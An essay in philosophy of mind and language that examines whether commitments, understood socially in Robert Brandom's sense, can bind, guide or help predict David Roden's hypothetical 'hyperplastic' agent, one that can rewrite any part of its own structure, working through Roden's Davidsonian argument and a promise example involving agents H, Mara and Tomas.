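# Can social commitments guide an agent that can rewrite its own physical structure?

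## An agent that can rewrite itself, and commitments that exist between people

A hyperplastic agent is a hypothetical agent that can alter any part of itself, as finely as it likes, and still be an agent with the same power afterwards. The philosopher David Roden developed the idea in his work on posthumans, by which he means powerful nonhuman agents that might arise from human technology. In the philosophy of language, Robert Brandom treats a commitment as a standing that a person has among other people, who hold her to it, rather than as a state of her mind.

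People who make promises usually cannot do much about the memories, habits and feelings that help them keep their word. A hyperplastic agent could quickly delete all of these. If a commitment is inside the agent, it looks just as easy to delete. But if it exists between people, at least part of it lies outside the agent's body, and it is less obvious what a rewrite could do to it.

### The hyperplastic agent

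Roden's 2015 paper *Reduction, Elimination and Radical Uninterpretability* defines a hyperplastic agent as one that can make "arbitrarily fine changes to any part of its functional or physical structure" without losing its agency or its hyperplasticity.

"Arbitrarily fine" means that the agent can make any change, however small, without altering neighbouring parts. Roden gives the example of an agent that dislikes some unpleasant memories associated with the taste of milk. A human, whom he calls a "merely plastic" agent, might need hours of cognitive behavioural therapy to get rid of them. The hyperplastic agent finds the groups of neurons and the pathways involved and breaks the link, so that remembering milk no longer triggers the unpleasant memories.

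"Any part" means that the agent has no protected core. Its physical structure is what it is made of, and its functional structure is how its parts work together. Roden uses "brain" loosely, for whatever systems in the agent are involved in cognition, perception or the control of behaviour, and he does not assume they are biological. The agent can therefore alter whatever stores its memories or carries its values, as well as the systems it uses to decide what to alter next.

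It must remain an agent through all this, but that is only a limited safeguard because Roden's idea of agency is thin. In *Disconnection at the Limit*, Roden (2018) describes a minimal agent as a self-maintaining system with some degree of "functional autonomy", a capacity to exploit the world to survive while becoming useful to other things in turn. A reviewer of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reads him as trying to build an account of agency free of any human psychology. On such an account, an agent could lose its memories, its attachments and its whole character in one day and still be an agent. The definition leaves open whether it would be the same agent.

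The last condition is that the agent keeps its ability to rewrite itself. After any change, it can still make others, including one that reverses the first. An agent that permanently prevented itself from editing some part of itself would no longer be hyperplastic.

The definition is best read as meaning that a hyperplastic agent can change any part of itself, at any level of detail, and has ways of doing so that leave intact its agency and its power to keep making such changes. Taken literally, the definition might suggest that no self-intervention (a direct change by the agent to its own structure) could harm the agent, but Roden can hardly mean that. He supposes that the agent will have an Agenda, a list of aims by which it selects its self-interventions, and that it will want to avoid changes that would kill it or undermine its hyperplasticity. If every change were safe, there would be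 nothing to avoid.

Under this definition, an agent may be able to make a change without being able to foresee what the change will do to its mind. Roden argues that, on a common view of how minds depend on bodies, it could not foresee what it would come to believe or want. Power over its own structure also does not give the agent power over anything else, such as another person's memory. Roden does not mention speed, although the contrast between hours of therapy and a simple cut suggests that he has quick changes in mind.

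Roden credits the original inspiration to Stephen Omohundro's speculations about the goals of intelligent machines. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. A system that pursues goals, on this account, will tend to study how it works and look for ways to work better. Self-improving systems will then be driven to clarify their goals and represent them as economic utility functions, which assign a number to each outcome according to how desirable it is. Roden took the idea of self-modification to its extreme in his book *Posthuman Life* (2014) and then in the 2015 paper. He works out what would follow if any agent, machine or not, had this one power in full, rather than predicting what advanced systems would tend to do, as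 Omohundro did.

In the 2018 essay, Roden calls hyperplasticity "an ideal limit", says that the interesting question is whether anything can approach it, and concedes that significant hyperplasticity may not be possible in worlds like ours. He offers the idea to correct parochial notions of agency and does not claim that it proves anything. That caution seems right. Physicists can learn from frictionless planes only because they know how to add the friction back in. A conclusion about a perfectly hyperplastic agent would likewise need further argument before it applied to an agent that can edit most of itself fairly well.

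### Commitment as a social status

Brandom's account starts by distinguishing normative statuses from normative attitudes. A normative status is a standing, such as being responsible for a debt or having the authority to give an order. The basic statuses are commitment and entitlement. A normative attitude (Brandom also says "deontic attitude") is taking or treating someone, oneself included, as having such a standing. An attitude need not be a thought. A shopkeeper who shouts after a departing customer to come back and pay is treating the customer as committed to paying, whatever either of them is thinking.

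In *A Spirit of Trust*, his book on Hegel, Brandom (2015) traces the history of views on whether normative statuses, such as obligations, depend on people's attitudes. In the traditional picture, subordinates owed obedience to their superiors, and ultimately to God, as a matter of objective fact, and neither the content nor the force of the obligation depended on anyone's attitudes. Modern thinkers held that statuses do depend on attitudes. The seventeenth-century jurist Samuel Pufendorf argued that intelligent beings impose obligations on a natural world that contains none, and that a superior's right to command depends in part on the consent of those who obey. Brandom thinks the moderns were right that attitudes institute statuses, but he follows Hegel in finding their view one-sided, because statuses also have authority over attitudes. A person can be wrong about what she owes, for example.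 On the Hegelian view he develops, normative statuses are entirely social, and arise where people recognise one another as able to take on responsibilities and to hold others responsible.

People can take two attitudes toward a commitment: they *attribute* it when they treat someone as having it, and *acknowledge* it when they treat it as their own. A man who insists that he never borrowed the ladder in his shed does not acknowledge a commitment to return it, though his neighbors may attribute one to him.

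Brandom calls the whole practice scorekeeping. Each participant keeps track of what everyone is committed and entitled to, and the significance of an act is the difference it makes to this score. There is no official score, and participants' scores can differ. *On Reason and Spectral Machines*, Roden's critical essay on Brandom, gives the example of someone who sees a masked figure in a red costume climbing a skyscraper and claims that Spiderman is climbing the building. She does not know that Spiderman is Peter Parker, so she is not yet entitled to say that Peter Parker is climbing it. A bystander who does know can infer this from her claim, and will then attribute to her a commitment that she does not attribute to herself.

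Roden retells two cases from Brandom's main work, *Making It Explicit* (1994), that illustrate how behaviour could give someone a status. In one, a ticket-taker lets in people who hand over a ticket and keeps out people who don't. By treating the ticket as authorising entry, the ticket-taker makes it authorise entry, and so gives the holder an entitlement. Brandom explains the ticket-taker's attitude in terms of reliable dispositions to respond differently to different people, including a disposition to withhold sanctions from those who have a ticket. This avoids assuming that the people in the story already have elaborate thoughts about rules. Several critics doubt that such dispositions can settle which rule is in force, but the case shows the kind of explanation Brandom wants to give.

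The other case involves a burden rather than a permission. A recruit who takes the Queen's shilling, the coin that seals his enlistment in the army, can be court-martialled if he fails to carry out his military duties. Suppose he took the coin while drunk, thinking it was a present. He doesn't believe he has enlisted, he never meant to, and the next morning he badly wants to go home. The army still treats him as a soldier. This may well be unjust, and a more humane practice would make an exception for drunks, but then the recruit would owe his release to the practice rather than to his own disbelief and reluctance.

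The same holds for assertions. Someone who says that a ball is red is committed to its being coloured, even if the thought never occurs to her. Someone who makes two claims without noticing that they conflict is committed to both, and others can fairly ask her to give one up. So a person can be committed to something she neither believes nor wants, which is why Brandom's account is interesting for an agent whose beliefs and wants can be edited.

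Intentions fit the same pattern. In *Action Norms and Practical Reasoning*, Brandom treats forming an intention as undertaking a commitment to act, which he says requires understanding what would count as fulfilling it. Someone who intends to put a ball through a hoop has to know what must be true for the attempt to succeed. Other people can know this too, and can often check whether she succeeded without asking her how she feels.

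Brandom likens commitment and entitlement to obligation and permission. Laurier (2009), in *Making "Reasons" Explicit*, argued that this analogy cannot be right, and that it is doubtful whether Brandom's notion of commitment is normative at all. The doubt is easiest to see with assertions, since the woman with the red ball does not obviously violate any duty if she never concludes that it is coloured. Promises seem more clearly normative, because another person can demand what was promised and has a grievance if it does not come.

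### Binding, guiding and predicting

A question such as "would its commitments mean anything to an agent like that?" combines three questions. The first is whether a commitment *binds* the agent, meaning that others can correctly hold the agent to it. The second is whether the commitment *guides* the agent, meaning that it affects what the agent chooses, including how it edits itself, if it can do so. The third is whether knowing about the commitment helps anyone *predict* what the agent will do.

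In ordinary life these mostly occur together, so they are easy to confuse, but one can occur without another. The recruit's commitment binds him even if he deserts on his first night, which is why the army can put him on trial. It did not guide his decision to desert, though it may have led him to choose a dark night. (Guidance here includes fear of the penalty as well as respect for the promise.) A woman who wrongly believes that she promised her aunt never to sell the piano may keep it for thirty years, guided by a commitment that does not exist. Neighbours can predict to the minute when a man will walk his dog, though he has promised nobody anything. And a conscientious official may give real weight to a promise every time it comes up, but consider so many other things that outsiders can never predict what she will do.

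Roden distinguishes what an agent is committed to doing from what it will do. He contrasts Brandom's scorekeeping practices with a Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer whose table of instructions determines what it does for each symbol it reads and each state it is in. The rules of a scorekeeping practice require or permit the next move but don't cause it. Someone could therefore know all of another person's commitments and still predict her behaviour poorly.

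The distinction matters because Roden makes two different claims about hyperplastic agents. The main conclusion of the 2015 paper is that talk of beliefs and desires would be useless for predicting or interpreting what such an agent does. The 2018 essay introduces the hyperplastic agent while discussing posthumans that "cannot answer to communal principles or norms", which is a claim about whether norms can bind them. An argument for the first claim is not by itself an argument for the second, though the two are connected. People hold one another to promises largely because they want to rely on them, and the practice of promising might not last very long if nobody could ever tell whether anyone would keep a promise.

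### H, Mara and Tomas

A small example can separate the three questions. H is a hyperplastic agent. On day 0, with Tomas as a witness, H promises Mara that it will pay her 100 coins on day 30 and that it will stay loyal to her. On day 10, H can rewrite anything in its own body.

The case assumes that Mara, Tomas and H already share a practice of promising, so all three treat H's words as a promise. Some philosophers would object that an agent like H could not belong to such a practice. Brandom's followers might reply that anything outside all such practices is not fully an agent. Without the assumption, H would not have made a promise on day 0, and there would be nothing to ask about on day 10.

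At the end of day 0, the three books match. Mara and Tomas each attribute both commitments to H, and H acknowledges both. Mara is also entitled to the money and can complain if it does not arrive. H owes Tomas nothing. Tomas matters because he is a scorekeeper with nothing to gain, and his record of the promise would survive if Mara forgot or lied about it.

The promise to pay is an outward promise, fulfilled if 100 coins pass from H to Mara on day 30, whatever H's state of mind. H might pay gladly, resentfully, or through some automatic arrangement whose purpose it no longer remembers, and Tomas could count the coins in each case. The promise of loyalty is about attitudes, which are the kind of thing H is best able to change. If H stopped caring about Mara and treated her well only out of calculation, it would arguably have broken this promise already, and Tomas would have nothing to count.

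By day 10, H presumably contains a record of the promises and inclinations to pay and to take Mara's side. H can erase the record, and it can weaken the inclinations, strengthen them or leave them alone. But it can't change what Mara and Tomas remember, or the fact that promises were made on day 0, just by rewriting its own body. If H could also alter Mara's and Tomas's minds, that would be a different case and might need a different answer.

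Suppose that H erases every trace of the promises. The promises still bind H if Mara and Tomas can correctly demand the 100 coins. Guidance depends on whether the promises influenced H's decision to erase them, or could have led H to keep them. On day 9, Mara has to decide whether to spend money she does not yet have, so she needs to predict what H will do.

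## The argument that such an agent could not plan in terms of its own beliefs and desires

Mara would normally predict what H will do from what H believes and wants. If H wants to keep her goodwill and believes that paying her will keep it, H will probably pay. Philosophers call this way of explaining and predicting behaviour intentional psychology, or folk psychology. They call beliefs, desires and intentions propositional attitudes, because each is an attitude toward a proposition, something that can be true or false, such as "Mara will get her money".

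In his 2015 paper, Roden argues that a hyperplastic agent could not use intentional psychology to plan changes to itself, and that nobody else, human or hyperplastic, could use it to predict or interpret what the agent did. He builds the argument on Donald Davidson's theory of mind, which gives intentional psychology a secure place alongside physics.

### Davidson's anomalous monism

Davidson, an American philosopher, called his theory anomalous monism. It is a monism because it holds that every event is physical, though some events are mental as well. It is anomalous because no strict laws govern events under their mental descriptions. As Roden presents it, the theory reconciles three claims:

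- Mental events cause physical events, and physical events cause mental events.
- Whenever one event causes another, a strict deterministic law covers the two.
- No strict deterministic laws allow anyone to predict or explain mental events.

These claims seem to conflict. In Roden's example, Helen sees blood in the kitchen, which causes her to believe that someone has murdered Justin. If causes require strict laws, a strict law must cover what she saw and what she came to believe. But then there seems to be a strict law for predicting a belief after all.

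Davidson's solution is to separate events from their descriptions. One event causes another however people describe them, but a law is a general statement and applies to events only under the right descriptions. Suppose the thing Anna complained about on Tuesday caused the thing her insurer paid for on Friday. This could be true, but nobody would look for a law of nature about things Anna complains about. To find the relevant laws, someone would have to redescribe the events as a burst pipe and a collapsed ceiling, and keep redescribing them until they reached the language of physics. Likewise, the sentence about Helen reports that one event caused another without stating the law that covers them.

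This also explains why each mental event is a physical event. Helen's belief has a cause, so a strict law covers it. Strict laws apply to events only under physical descriptions, so her belief must have a physical description, which makes it a physical event. Philosophers call this view token identity because it identifies mental events with physical events one at a time. It does not follow that the same belief in someone else, or in Helen next year, would be the same kind of physical event.

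Davidson argues that no strict law could link the two kinds of description because people attribute beliefs holistically, in the light of everything else they know about a person. Suppose that Helen tells her neighbours that someone has murdered Justin, and an hour later lays a place for him at dinner. She may have been rehearsing a play, or she may be in shock. The neighbours will settle on whichever interpretation makes the best overall sense of her, and they may change their minds tomorrow without learning anything new about her neurons at the moment she spoke.

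Suppose a scientist proposes that a person is in brain state P if and only if she believes that someone has murdered Justin. Such a law, which connects the terms of one theory with those of another, is called a bridge law. Physical theory alone determines whether she is in P. But the attribution of the belief can be revised for reasons that have no bearing on whether she is in P, because the attribution of mental states must, in Davidson's words, be "responsible to the background of reasons, beliefs, and intentions of the individual".

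One might object that the neighbours were wrong at first, and that a law could still link P with what Helen really believed. A follower of Davidson would answer that there is no fact about what she really believed apart from what makes the best sense of her. Roden assumes this substantial claim without defending it. He adds that a similar result follows if one starts from implicit norms instead of beliefs, which is one way the argument might extend to commitments.

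### Roden's argument

The argument runs as follows. The numbering is not Roden's, and he leaves some of the steps implicit.

1. A hyperplastic agent can make arbitrarily fine changes to any part of its structure.
2. Each of the agent's mental states is also a physical state.
3. So for any belief or desire that the agent has, some self-intervention would replace it with a physical state that no longer fits that psychological description.
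4. No strict laws link physical descriptions of states with psychological ones.
5. Without such laws, the agent could infer the psychological result of a self-intervention only from rules of thumb about its past interventions.
6. Such rules are reliable only for creatures whose basic design stays fairly constant, and a hyperplastic agent's design does not.
7. So the agent cannot reliably infer the psychological result of any self-intervention.
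8. The agent selects its self-interventions by an Agenda, which can list only results that the agent can reliably infer from physical facts about itself.
9. So the Agenda cannot be in psychological terms.
10. The agent also cannot assume that it will keep a belief until it finds evidence against it, because a self-intervention could remove the belief whatever the evidence.
11. So the agent cannot use intentional psychology to predict its own behaviour, and nobody else can use it to predict or interpret the agent.

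An Agenda in psychological terms might include becoming more patient or ceasing to resent a rival. If Roden is right, a hyperplastic agent could not use such entries, because it could not tell which physical changes would satisfy them. The entries in its Agenda would all have to be about its future physical condition.

Roden's 2018 essay uses the example of believing that Lima is the capital of Peru. A human who believes this can assume, roughly, that she will go on believing it unless she comes across evidence that some other city is the capital. On Roden's account, a hyperplastic agent could have no evidence that its next self-intervention would not delete the belief.

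Roden calls the outcome "instrumental elimination". He thinks that hyperplastic agents would stop using psychological descriptions because they would get nothing out of them, much as sailors might give up on charts of a sandbank that moves every night, even though the sandbank is still there. This differs from eliminative materialism, the more familiar view that there are no beliefs or desires because folk psychology is a false theory. Roden's argument assumes that the agent has states that psychological descriptions fit.

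Roden's 2018 essay goes further, calling hyperplasticity a possible route to what the novelist R. Scott Bakker calls the "semantic apocalypse", in which science, having removed meaning from the rest of nature, removes persons as well. The argument supports a much weaker conclusion, because a vocabulary could stop being useful for prediction even if the things it describes still exist.

There is no known published reply to the argument. The paper is available online, but the publication list in Roden's *Curriculum Vitae* omits it, though the list includes a 2013 magazine piece on hyperplasticity. The review of *Posthuman Life* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews does not mention hyperplastic agents.

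### The memory of milk

Roden's own example of hyperplasticity seems to count against his conclusion. In it, an agent with unpleasant memories associated with milk locates the pathways involved and breaks the link. Its aim of getting rid of the memories is psychological, and it seems to know which pathways to alter and how the change will affect its mind.

Roden could reply that he gives the example only to explain his definition, before he applies Davidson's view to hyperplastic agents. The example would then illustrate what the agent can do to itself, and Roden need not assume that the agent knows how to get the effect it wants. A being with perfect instruments could cut any link in its brain without knowing which link was which. But such a being would be less able to change itself as it wanted than a human with a good therapist, and the example does not give that impression.

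He could also say that the agent's real goal is physical, to stop one group of neurons from activating another. The agent can infer that result from physical facts, so the result can go on the Agenda. This is a better reply, but the plan still involves psychology. The agent chose those neurons because it connected them with memories it disliked. Without that connection, it would have no reason to cut there rather than anywhere else.

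The example does help Roden in one respect. The cut guarantees only that remembering milk will no longer set off certain activity, and the agent may or may not have lost the memories. Suppose the milk was sour and made the agent ill. After the cut, the agent might still distrust the dairy and be puzzled that it does. One interpreter might say that it has forgotten the incident, and another that it remembers but no longer minds. Physical facts about the cut may not settle who is right. But the agent does not need to know this if it only wanted to drink a glass of milk without distress.

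### Strict laws and rules of thumb

Davidson claims that there are no *strict* psychophysical laws, meaning laws that hold without exception. This allows rough generalisations, which people rely on constantly. An anaesthetist who gives a patient the usual dose can be confident that the patient will feel nothing when the surgeon begins. No strict law links the drug to the absence of pain, and very occasionally a patient wakes up, but the anaesthetist can still plan around what the patient will feel.

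So Roden moves too quickly when he writes that the unreliability of the agent's inferences "follows simply because there are no psychophysical laws". If reliable inference required strict laws, humans could not make psychological plans either, but they do. The problem is harder to see in the 2018 essay, which calls Roden's assumption "modest" even though it includes the claim that nobody can infer mental life from physical facts. Someone could accept that psychology does not reduce to physics and still think that a large dose of anaesthetic is good evidence of what a patient will feel.

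The argument therefore depends mostly on a brief remark about rough generalisations. Roden allows that they may be reliable for creatures whose design stays much the same, but says that a hyperplastic agent is "protean" and cannot assume that what held in one phase of its existence will hold in the next. This is a good point, because the anaesthetist's knowledge comes from patients with similar nervous systems and would be of little use for a patient who had replaced his nervous system.

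The argument uses both Davidson's thesis and the remark about protean agents because it has to block two ways of predicting the result of a change. Strict psychophysical laws would hold for every design, so an agent that knew them could use them however much it had changed. Davidson's thesis rules out such laws. Rules of thumb may hold only for a particular design, and an agent that keeps changing its design will keep moving beyond the designs they cover. But Roden needs only the claim that the agent has no psychophysical generalisations that carry over between very different designs, rather than all of anomalous monism. This claim could be true for more ordinary reasons, such as that nobody has discovered any.

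An agent can also plan with inferences that are not very reliable. Suppose it wants to be less afraid of heights and is choosing between two self-interventions. Its best estimate is that one has a 60 per cent chance of working and the other a 40 per cent chance, and they are otherwise equally good. Neither inference is very reliable, but the agent has a clear reason to choose the first intervention. A psychological aim becomes useless for planning only if the agent has no idea which changes are more likely to achieve it. People pursue many aims with worse odds, such as raising a child to be kind. To show that psychological aims have no place on the Agenda, Roden would have to show that the agent's evidence is worthless, but he has argued only that it is unreliable.

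### Whether the agent would change everything

By definition, a hyperplastic agent can change any part of itself. Roden's 2018 essay adds that such agents would "lack structural invariance beyond the bare fact of hyperplasticity itself". This could mean that no part of the agent is safe from change, or that no part actually stays the same for long. Only the first follows from the definition, but the objection to rules of thumb requires that the agent's design actually keep changing. A pianist who could retune any string at any moment can still rely on her piano as long as she leaves it alone.

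It is also unclear why the agent would change so much. Roden himself says that it will not tinker with itself arbitrarily. If it cannot tell what a large change would do to its mind, it has a reason to make small ones. Omohundro lists goal preservation among the drives of rational systems, and an agent with that drive would have another reason to leave parts of itself alone.

The agent's ability to make arbitrarily fine changes would help it learn about itself, because it could alter one small thing, hold everything else constant, and see what happens. Suppose that H changes one component a month and takes a week to learn how it now tends to react. Then H's rules of thumb are up to date for about three weeks in every four. If H changed a component every day, it would never catch up. So the quality of the agent's self-knowledge depends on how fast it changes compared with how fast it learns,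 and the definition of hyperplasticity doesn't specify either rate.

Small changes can have large effects, so even a careful agent would sometimes get an unpleasant surprise. It could often reverse the change if it still wanted to, though restoring its old structure might not restore its old state of mind if its mental states depend on anything else. But a change might remove the preference that would have led the agent to undo it. For example, an agent that makes itself a little less curious may also lose interest in finding out whether that was a mistake.

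Roden's argument is more convincing over long periods. H might predict the effect of each of a thousand small changes reasonably well just before making it, but H cannot predict at the start where all thousand will lead. By the hundredth change, H may be choosing by a different Agenda, and rules of thumb it learned from its early design may no longer apply. So a hyperplastic agent could perhaps make psychological plans for next week but not for the distant future. People also predict their own attitudes less well over decades than over days, although the agent's problem might be much worse.

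### Keeping a belief

Even if the Agenda contained only physical entries, psychology could still help to explain what the agent does. Roden describes it as *wishing* to change itself in some ways rather than others. An agent that wants to cut a link, and believes that a pulse of current will cut it, has a desire and a belief about physical matters. An observer who knew about both would have good reason to expect the pulse.

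To resist this, Roden must rely on his argument that the agent could never count on a desire or belief to persist, because a self-intervention could remove it at any time. The observer's prediction works only if the desire and the belief last long enough to produce the action.

Roden's conclusion is stronger than his premises allow. Given the agent's powers, some self-intervention would delete its belief about Lima, but it does not follow that, for all the agent can tell, *any* self-intervention might. A man who could burn his house down in many ways can still be confident that it will survive his watering the plants. If H has adjusted its hearing 500 times and its geographical beliefs have survived every time, it has some evidence that its belief about Lima will survive the next adjustment to its hearing. Roden would say that this evidence comes from earlier designs, but that reply is weak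 if those designs differed from the present one only slightly, and only in their hearing.

People can assume that they will keep a well-supported belief unless they find evidence against it. This rule is rough, because people also lose such beliefs through head injuries, dementia and ordinary forgetting. A hyperplastic agent could follow the same rule with an added exception for changes it makes to itself that might affect the belief. Unlike a head injury, such a change is the agent's own decision, so if it has no plans to edit itself this afternoon, it can expect to believe this evening what it believes now.

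### Newer accounts of reduction

Roden acknowledges that the argument depends on a disputed assumption. The case against psychophysical laws applies to reductions that use bridge laws, but some accounts of reduction do without them. Roden cites the philosopher John Bickle in support of such accounts. Some of them also do not treat theories as sets of sentences, so they do not require matching sentences about neurons with sentences about beliefs.

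A reductionist could also deny that psychology is a special case. Perhaps no scientific theory is a set of generalisations, and perhaps every theory needs outside vocabulary to describe the situations it applies to. Davidson's contrast between physics, as a closed system of laws, and psychology, as an open practice of interpretation, would then look much less sharp. Roden does not try to answer these points. He assumes that Davidson's account is right or can be repaired to withstand them.

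The concession may weaken Roden's argument less than it seems to, because a successful reduction can be local. Physicists explain the temperature of a gas by the motion of its molecules, but they need a different explanation for the temperature of radiation in empty space. A reduction of human psychology to human neuroscience might be local in the same way. It could show an agent with a humanlike brain exactly where to cut to lose an unpleasant memory, but be useless once that agent had replaced its brain with something quite different. For an agent that changes its design drastically, a local reduction is no better than a good rule of thumb. It would greatly help an agent that mostly stays as it is, but Roden's argument was already harder to make for that agent.

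### Whether human beings could interpret it

Davidson used the term "radical interpretation" for working out what someone means and believes without a dictionary or any prior knowledge of their opinions. Suppose an interpreter hears a stranger say an unfamiliar word whenever it starts to rain. She guesses that he has noticed the rain and is remarking on it, and so forms a guess about his belief and his word together. She is relying on the principle of charity, the assumption that a speaker's beliefs are mostly true and reasonably consistent by her own standards. Roden argues that charity is no use with hyperplastic agents because it works by attributing beliefs and other attitudes. Human beings could not understand such agents without giving up the concepts they use to understand themselves.

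The absence of psychophysical laws cannot explain why the interpreter fails, though, because she never used any. She works from what the stranger says and does, and knows nothing about his neurons. If she needed laws linking brains to beliefs, then on Davidson's own view she could not understand her next-door neighbour either.

Rapid change could stop her from interpreting the stranger. Suppose he says his word in bright sunshine. If he is human, she can put it down to a joke, a mistake or a second meaning, and wait for more evidence. If he is hyperplastic, he may have altered his eyesight, his use of the word or his interest in telling the truth, and he may alter it again before she has heard enough to tell which. As with the agent's knowledge of itself, whether she can interpret him depends on how much he changes and how often. He might be impossible to interpret in some weeks and fairly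 easy in others.

Taking both Davidson and this conclusion seriously raises another difficulty. On Davidson's account, the beliefs we should attribute to an agent are those that make the best overall sense of it. If nobody, including the agent itself, could ever make sense of a hyperplastic agent in terms of beliefs and desires, it is hard to see why it would count as having beliefs at all. But the argument was about whether the agent could predict what would happen to its beliefs, which assumes that it has some.

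Roden discusses a related problem in his 2018 essay, in an imaginary exchange between the monsters Scylla and Charybdis. Scylla thinks there can be agents that nobody can recognise as agents. Charybdis finds this absurd, since a concept cannot cover things it does not apply to. Roden doubts that siding with Charybdis would help, because it leaves only the claim that agents are whatever we call agents, given our background practices. That may be a fair complaint about agency in general, but it does not explain how, on a theory that ties belief to interpretation, an agent could have beliefs that no interpreter could identify even in principle.

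Mara is better placed than a radical interpreter because she and H already share a language, and she knows something about how H behaved when it made its promises. If H changes little between day 0 and day 9, her ordinary guesses about what it believes and wants should be about as reliable as they would be with a human. But if H rebuilds itself on the night of day 9, those guesses may be useless by morning, and she may not know that H has changed.

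## Whether the argument extends from beliefs to commitments

On day 9, Mara had difficulty predicting H from what it believes and wants. On Brandom's account, by contrast, a promise is a standing that H has among other people, so an argument about H's beliefs might not apply to its promises. Roden thinks the difficulty extends to norms, but he says so only briefly.

### What Roden says about norms

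In the 2015 paper, after arguing that no law could match beliefs with brain states, Roden adds that an "analogous result" follows if the space of reasons is structured by implicit norms, which do not reduce to regularities in behaviour. ("Space of reasons" is the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars's term for the setting in which people justify what they think and do.) Roden makes this remark before introducing hyperplastic agents. He means that norms cannot be reduced to physics either, and it takes further argument to show that a hyperplastic agent could not plan around norms.

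Roden's essay on Brandom uses an example of Saul Kripke's to explain why norms might not reduce to behaviour. Suppose someone has only ever added numbers below 57. Her answers fit both the rule for addition and a rule Kripke calls "quus", which gives the sum if both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. Her past answers do not settle which rule she was following, so following a rule cannot just be behaving in a regular way. Brandom also refuses to appeal to the answers she is disposed to give, because people can be disposed to make mistakes.

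The same goes for debts. If H has paid every debt so far, its record fits both the rule "pay what you owe" and the rule "pay what you owe until day 30, and nothing after that". Tomas's record also fits both rules, yet nobody concludes that his promises cannot guide him. If H is worse off than Tomas, it must be because H changes so much more.

In the 2018 essay, Roden describes posthumans that "cannot answer" to communal norms, and he says that the folk psychology "underlying our communal attachments" would be useless to a hyperplastic agent. He may be assuming that people answer to norms by thinking about what they believe and intend, so an agent with no use for the ideas of belief and intention could not do this. That would explain why the agent cannot respond when somebody holds it to a norm, but not why nobody could correctly hold it to one, which "cannot answer" could also mean.

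Roden's essay on Brandom comes closest to a fuller statement. He says that his conclusion about beliefs and desires also follows from the anti-reductionism that Brandom "arguably" shares with Davidson, and his reason again concerns prediction. But he also reports that, for Brandom, we attribute a belief to someone to work out what she is committed or entitled to say or do. Someone who uses belief talk for that purpose loses much less when it stops yielding predictions.

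### A version of the argument for commitments

Roden does not spell out in these passages how the argument would apply to commitments. The version below is a reconstruction that follows his argument about beliefs as closely as possible.

1. A commitment guides a hyperplastic agent only if the agent can choose its self-interventions by whether they would leave it keeping the commitment.
2. To choose in this way, the agent must be able to infer from a physical plan whether its future self will acknowledge the commitment and honour it.
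3. Whether an agent acknowledges or honours a commitment is a normative matter, and no strict laws link normative descriptions to physical ones.
4. Rules of thumb could link them only for an agent whose design stays fairly constant, and a hyperplastic agent's design does not.
5. So the agent cannot infer from a physical plan whether its future self will acknowledge or honour the commitment.
6. So the commitment cannot guide the agent.

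Step 1 is a strong claim. If H puts some coins aside on day 5 because of its promise, the promise has guided it, whatever H does to itself on day 6. The step is more plausible for guidance that lasts. If the promise affects how H spends its money but not how H rewrites itself, one careless rewrite could end the promise's influence. H could also let the promise guide its rewrites in a crude way, by making none until day 30. It would need some confidence that the parts it leaves alone will keep working as before, but it wouldn't need any laws about minds.

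Step 2 conflates acknowledging a commitment with honouring it. For example, a man whose bank pays his rent while he is unconscious in hospital honours his lease without acknowledging it.

Someone might resist step 3 by looking for the part of H that acknowledges rules. The philosopher Ray Brassier holds that a "recognitional mechanism" triggers an agent's acknowledgement of a rule, with no need for a conscious self. H could then find this mechanism and leave it unchanged. Roden (2019), in *Promethean and Posthuman Freedom*, objects that Brassier struggles to explain how rules relate to the natural regularities they depend on. If that is right, H could preserve the mechanism exactly and still wonder whether the mechanism was recognising the same rule once it was wired into a new brain.

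Step 4 has the same weakness as its counterpart in the argument about beliefs, since H might mostly leave its design alone.

### A commitment is not a forecast

Suppose Tomas asks H on day 9 whether it will pay, and H truthfully answers that it has no idea. Mara could fairly point out that H made her a promise and that she never asked it for a prediction.

Simonelli (2020), in *The Normative/Agentive Correspondence*, separates two senses of "must". In the sense that matters for Brandom's scorekeeping, someone must do what she is committed to doing. In what Simonelli calls the agentive sense, she must do whatever she cannot help doing. A man who says that after one Pringle he just has to eat another is not claiming a duty to eat it. In the first sense, H must pay Mara. Roden's argument is about whether anyone can know what H will do, and not knowing that does not cancel a debt. A caterer who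 accepts two weddings for the same Saturday may not know which one she will serve, but both couples can hold her to her promise.

The caterer should not have accepted the second wedding, but did accept it, so the second couple has something to complain about. Perhaps H should not have promised either, if it could not tell what it would be like by day 30. In Brandom's terms, H may have undertaken a commitment to which it was not entitled, but it has still undertaken it.

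This is a good answer to the claim that norms cannot bind a hyperplastic agent, but it does not answer the six-step argument, which is about guidance. People often need forecasts to keep their promises, even though a promise is not itself a forecast. For example, a surgeon who has promised to operate on Thursday morning should not take a sleeping pill of unknown strength on Wednesday night. H is in a similar position before every rewrite, except that it may know even less about the rewrite's effects than she does about the pill's. Its promise gives it a reason to avoid changes that would stop it from paying, but it cannot act on that reason if it has no idea which changes those are.

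Simonelli thinks that Brandom describes commitments only from the position of someone keeping score, and leaves out the thinker. He proposes that what others take a thinker to be committed to has a counterpart in what she finds herself rationally compelled to judge. He works this out for perception and inference, but promises seem to have both sides too. Mara attributes a debt to H, and H, considering the debt, finds that it has to pay. H could rewrite itself so that it no longer finds this, while Mara still attributes the debt to it.

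Commitments might also help Mara predict H without considering its beliefs and desires. *Making Folk Psychology Explicit*, a paper that applies Brandom's scorekeeping to the way people understand one another, argues that people usually explain actions by citing facts about the world. A man buys a woman a present because it is her birthday, and nobody needs to add that he believes it is her birthday and wants to please her. Gordon, a philosopher whose work the paper draws on, suggests that such explanations depend on an agent's policies rather than on causal laws. Mara could therefore expect her money because it is day 30 and H owes it to her.

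The shortcut works best when both parties see the facts the same way. According to the paper, interpreters can usually leave out beliefs and desires when the agent has the same ones they do. After a large rewrite, Mara could not assume that H still regarded a debt as a reason to do anything. She would have to ask what it now believed and wanted, which the shortcut was meant to spare her.

### Coins and loyalty

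H may be able to get around step 2 in the case of the promised 100 coins. It can put on its Agenda that 100 coins should be in Mara's strongbox on day 30, which is a physical outcome and so the kind of entry Roden allows. Before each rewrite, H can work out whether the coins will still arrive. It could build a device to deliver them, or arrange its own body so that its arm will do it. It does not have to know whether its future self will remember Mara or care about her. H may even be better placed than a human debtor, who cannot inspect whatever in her determines whether she will get to the bank.

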